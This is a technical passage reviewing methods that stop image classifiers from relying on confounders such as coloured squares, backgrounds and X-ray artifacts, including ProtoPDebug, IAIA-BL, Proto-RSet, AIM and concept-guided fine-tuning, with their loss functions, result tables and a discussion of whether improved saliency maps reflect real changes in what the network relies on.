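Several groups have trained networks on the same confounded pictures with a different objective. In most of their experiments, the network then relied less on the confounder. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from confounded labels combined with a loss that the network can lower by using any cue that predicts them, rather than from fine-tuning itself. It is harder to say whether the explanations also became more accurate, because many of these methods train the explanation directly.

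### Penalising sensitivity to marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a loss that penalises a network for responding to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

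Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class of picture $n$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ of that picture. The first term is the usual classification error, and the last keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. The middle term grows when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the predicted log-probabilities. Ross et al. could have rewarded large gradients on relevant pixels instead, but those gradients should be small whenever the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

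Their clearest experiment used artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule separates the classes perfectly, but with ordinary training the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule from the same images. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. With a weaker penalty for using the corners, or fewer marked images, the network used a mixture of both rules.

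The second experiment, Decoy MNIST, resembles confounded CUB. Each picture of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in training but is random in testing. Without the penalty, the network correctly classified 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% when trained and tested on ordinary digits. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the problem.

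If nobody knows which evidence is wrong, the method can still produce alternative networks. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network that has to avoid using them. On the artificial images, the first two networks found the two rules and the third did no better than guessing. An expert can then choose between networks that are equally accurate for different reasons.

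These were small networks trained from scratch, so the results concern training in general. They show that the loss can determine which of two equally good cues a network uses, but not how easily a large pretrained network can be made to use different cues.

### From marked pixels to forbidden prototypes

Barnett and colleagues adapted the idea to ProtoPNet in 2021. Their method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for activating on irrelevant pixels:

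$$\ell_{\text{IAIA}} = \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{(x,m,y)\in D}\left(\sum_{p\in P_y}\lVert(1-m)\odot a_p(x)\rVert + \sum_{p\notin P_y}\lVert a_p(x)\rVert\right)$$

The map $a_p(x)$ is prototype $p$'s activation on picture $x$, stretched to the picture's size, and the mask $m$ is 1 on relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. The first sum penalizes prototypes of the correct class $y$ for activating outside the bird, and the second penalizes prototypes of other classes for activating anywhere. Like the penalty on gradients, this loss requires someone to draw a mask for each picture, because a mask for one picture does not show where the background is in another.

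Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug to avoid this work. For each prototype, a user looks at the five training pictures that activate it most. If the activation covers a confounder, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation, runs the cut-out through the backbone, and stores the resulting vector in a list of forbidden concepts. The user can forbid the concept for one class or for all of them, and can add cut-outs of good evidence to a second list of concepts to keep. The program then fine-tunes the network with two additional losses and shows the user the new prototypes. These steps repeat until the user finds no more confounders.

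For $K$ classes, with forbidden concepts $F_y$ and valid concepts $V_y$ for class $y$, the forgetting and remembering losses are

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y}\text{act}(p,f), \qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\min_{p\in P_y,\,c\in V_y}\text{act}(p,c)$$

where $\text{act}$ is ProtoPNet's usual activation. The forgetting loss is high if any prototype of a class responds strongly to something forbidden. The remembering loss is high if any prototype of the class responds weakly to something valid.

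In the earlier invented example, where a coloured square competes with a bill, ProtoPNet's own losses favoured the square by 0.33. The forgetting loss reverses this preference. Bontempelli and colleagues gave it a weight of 100, so with five classes each unit of activation on a forbidden square adds 20 to the total loss. A prototype at a squared distance of 0.1 from the square has an activation of 2.40, which adds 48. If the bill prototype lies at a squared distance of 2 from the square, it adds only 8. On the same pictures, the total loss now favours the bill by about 40.

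The forgetting loss also discourages the network from learning the square again, which simply deleting the prototype would not do.

### Results on squares, backgrounds and X-rays

On confounded CUB, ProtoPDebug was given one cut-out of each coloured square, three in total. IAIA-BL was given masks for three pictures, or for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training pictures. With three masks, it did no better on the unmarked test pictures than an uncorrected ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with a mask for every training picture it did worse than a ProtoPNet trained without squares, which ProtoPDebug matched. Bontempelli and colleagues chose the weight of IAIA-BL's penalty by its score on the test set, which favoured IAIA-BL in this respect, though they tried only four values.

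All these networks had the same kind of frozen backbone, and all except the clean control trained on the same confounded pictures, so the additional loss must explain why ProtoPDebug did better than ProtoPNet. But the experiment cannot show whether the loss would also protect a backbone that was being fine-tuned. The feedback was available from the start of training, so it prevented the network from learning the shortcut instead of correcting it afterwards. ProtoPDebug still sometimes chose a prototype of water, which nobody had forbidden.

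The experiment on ordinary CUB photographs did test repair. The researchers corrected a trained ProtoPNet over two rounds, using laypeople's judgements of highlighted patches. One person could judge all 249 patches, including those in a final check, in about 25 minutes. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score, then the average share of the two prototypes' strongest activation that lies on the bird. The middle column comes from the first version of Bontempelli and colleagues' paper, which has the same scores for the uncorrected network.

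| Species | ProtoPNet | ProtoPDebug, first version | ProtoPDebug, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 / 75% | 0.51 / 83% | 0.54 / 84% |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 / 61% | 0.40 / 92% | 0.64 / 95% |
| Green violetear | 0.67 / 60% | 0.83 / 90% | 0.93 / 89% |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 / 79% | 0.60 / 94% | 0.52 / 95% |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 / 86% | 0.75 / 84% | 0.82 / 89% |
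| Average | 0.56 / 72% | 0.62 / 88% | 0.69 / 90% |

The average F1 score improved in both versions, but the gains for individual species varied widely. The flycatcher gained 2 points in one version and 26 in the other, although its prototypes ended up almost equally well placed on the bird in both. The description of the dataset implies that the test birds stood on other species' backgrounds. If so, the higher F1 scores show that the networks relied less on the original backgrounds.

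On the COVID-19 X-rays, the F1 score on images from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after three rounds of correction. The corrected network probably did better than labelling every X-ray negative, but it still performed poorly. Without the remembering loss, the score was 0.44 instead of 0.55 after two rounds and 0.40 instead of 0.54 after three. The loss probably mattered because the network had learned so little about the lungs that removing its confounders left it with almost nothing to use. Bontempelli and colleagues did not test IAIA-BL on the X-rays or the ordinary photographs, so its disadvantage is established only for the squares.

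### Removing prototypes without retraining the backbone

Another approach leaves the backbone and the remaining prototypes unchanged and adjusts only the prototypes' weights in the last layer. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reports that users can correct PIP-Net's reasoning by disabling unwanted prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues developed a more careful version, Proto-RSet, which approximates the set of all last layers whose training loss stays below a chosen limit. When a user rejects a prototype, Proto-RSet looks for a last layer in this set that gives the prototype zero weight. If there is none, it warns the user that the network cannot stay below the loss limit without that prototype.

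In their study with coloured squares on photographs of 100 species, they used several methods to apply each participant's removals. The table gives the average computing time and the change in accuracy on validation photographs without squares, with standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rejected weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
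| Retrain the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was fast and predictable, and it removed the rejected prototypes completely. With one participant's feedback, 7 of Proto-RSet's prototypes (0.5%) still lay mostly on a square, compared with 21 of ProtoPDebug's (6.3%). ProtoPDebug only discourages forbidden concepts, and here there were a hundred colours instead of three.

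Proto-RSet made the displayed prototypes cleaner but did not improve the network's recognition of birds without squares. It left the backbone and the other prototypes unchanged after the confounded training. A network that has learned too little about the birds needs further training or better features.

Donnelly and colleagues' skin cancer example shows how much a network can depend on a doubtful prototype. They removed 9 of 21 prototypes, which raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. They then removed a tenth, which also looked confounded, despite a warning from Proto-RSet, and accuracy fell to 57.9%. This loss does not show that the prototype was medically valid, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and a confounder shared by both sets would produce the same result.

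### Feedback without a human annotator

Two newer methods fine-tune convolutional networks or vision transformers without asking people to mark anything. AIM, by Alshami and colleagues, uses only the class labels. At several stages $\ell$ of a network, a small additional network looks at the features and produces a mask $B_\ell$ of zeros and ones. The features $T_\ell$ at that stage pass on only where the mask is 1:

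$$O_\ell = T_\ell \odot B_\ell, \qquad \ell_{\text{mask}} = (r_\ell - \tau)^2$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the share of positions the mask keeps and $\tau$ is the target, which falls from 100% to 35% or 25% during training. The masks start from the deepest features, which carry the most information about the object, and work back towards earlier ones. AIM reached 89% accuracy on CUB, compared with 73% or 84%, depending on the version, when the researchers applied masks from the early stages forwards.

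AIM greatly improves accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds, as the earlier table showed. Alshami and colleagues got their best result on the fully confounded version of Waterbirds with a variant that keeps 35% of the positions at two stages. It raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 78.1%, and the share of the saliency map's credit on the bird from 57.2% to 68.5%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone is not to blame, because both networks started from ImageNet features and trained on pictures in which the background always matched the label.

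Changing the data helped about as much. An ordinary network scored 81.6% on the version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the training birds have mismatched backgrounds, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

It is less clear why AIM keeps the bird instead of the water. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that must select among features will keep those that generalise best. But when the background always matches the label, the training loss does not directly show which features those are. The researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that the masks just keep the centre of the picture. On photographs with the bird at the edge, AIM still beat the ordinary network by 79.3% to 77.0%.

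Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, let other AI models supply the annotation. A language model lists visible concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model finds these concepts in the training pictures and combines them into one mask $S$. The method then computes a relevance map $\Phi$ with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and fine-tunes the network to make the map match the mask:

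$$\ell_{\text{align}} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

The first term rewards relevance on the concepts and the second penalises it everywhere else ($\bar S$). A further loss encourages the network to keep its current predictions. Fine-tuning used only 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes.

The table shows the accuracy of one vision transformer, ViT-B, with parts of the loss removed. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds.

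| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Full method | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% |
| No reward for relevance on concepts | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% |
| No penalty for relevance elsewhere | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| No loss for keeping predictions | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% |
| Correct labels instead of own predictions | 82.6% | 21.4% | 41.6% |

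The full method improved accuracy on both difficult collections without reducing it on ordinary ImageNet pictures. (Other tables in the paper give accuracies of up to 27.8% for the same network on ImageNet-A.) On ImageNet-A, most of the gain depended on the penalty for relevance outside the concepts, which is consistent with the network having relied too much on backgrounds. Averaged over four networks, the 500 classes left out of the fine-tuning gained as much as the others, about 8 points on one collection and 6 on the other, so the networks had not just memorised new cues for the classes used in fine-tuning.

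However, these pictures are difficult for many reasons besides their backgrounds. Some of the largest gains came on synthetic pictures of rotated objects, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.2%. Two older methods, including the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty, reached 42.2% and 44.8% on these pictures. Elisha and colleagues also report no control network that was fine-tuned for the same time using only the loss for keeping predictions, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training.

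Automatic masks also leave the choice of evidence to a language model. Elisha and colleagues allow concepts from outside the object because, they say, water can help identify a duck. If a developer wants a network to classify waterbirds by their bodies, such a mask could teach it the shortcut that the feedback should remove.

### Repairing the map without the model

The main objection to all these methods is that training can change the explanation while the network keeps its shortcut. A penalty on gradients, for example, measures only the effect of small changes. Let $s$ be the visibility of a coloured square, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose the network adds

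$$g(s) = \frac{4}{1+e^{-20(s-0.5)}}$$

to the log-odds of one species. Adding the square raises the log-odds by almost exactly 4, but the slope at $s = 1$ is only 0.004. A straight line with the same total effect would have a slope of 4 and a squared penalty more than a million times as large. Training could therefore lower the penalty by flattening the response near the training pictures, and a gradient map would no longer show the square. The random shades in Decoy MNIST's test pictures could expose such a network, because its accuracy would still suffer.

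Gairola and colleagues showed that adding the same amount to every class score changes the relevance map for a class without changing any prediction. Ross and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it uses log-probabilities, but Elisha and colleagues propagate a single class score, so their maps can change in this way. AIM's masks remove positions, but the features at the bird's position can still carry information about the water. People preferred AIM's maps to the ordinary network's in 70.7% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether those features carry such information, because a map can look better without being more faithful.

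There is some evidence that saliency maps can improve without a matching improvement in the model's performance. Elisha and colleagues report that without the loss for preserving predictions, the maps closely resembled the object's outline but accuracy fell severely. On ordinary pictures, accuracy was actually less than 2 points below the original network's, but most of the gain on ImageNet-A disappeared. The flycatcher in Bontempelli and colleagues' two versions is a similar case. In the first version, the share of activation on the bird rose by about 31 points, but F1 rose by only 2.

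Better-looking maps are therefore not enough, so the most convincing studies also measure accuracy on pictures where the confounder no longer predicts the label. The objection is weakest against AIM's results on Waterbirds, because a network that still relied on the background would misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds. It still applies to Donnelly and colleagues' results, because accuracy on pictures without the squares did not improve.

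ProtoPDebug's result on confounded CUB only partly shows whether the corrected network stopped using the squares. The network recognised unmarked birds as well as a network trained without squares, so it must have learned the birds' own features. But no test picture contained a square, and a network can use both the bird's features and the square. In Bacha and George's experiment, networks that still recognised dogs without a coloured patch labelled ships with the patch as dogs. Pasting a black-footed albatross's square onto a picture of a sooty albatross would show whether ProtoPDebug's network still used the square when it was present.
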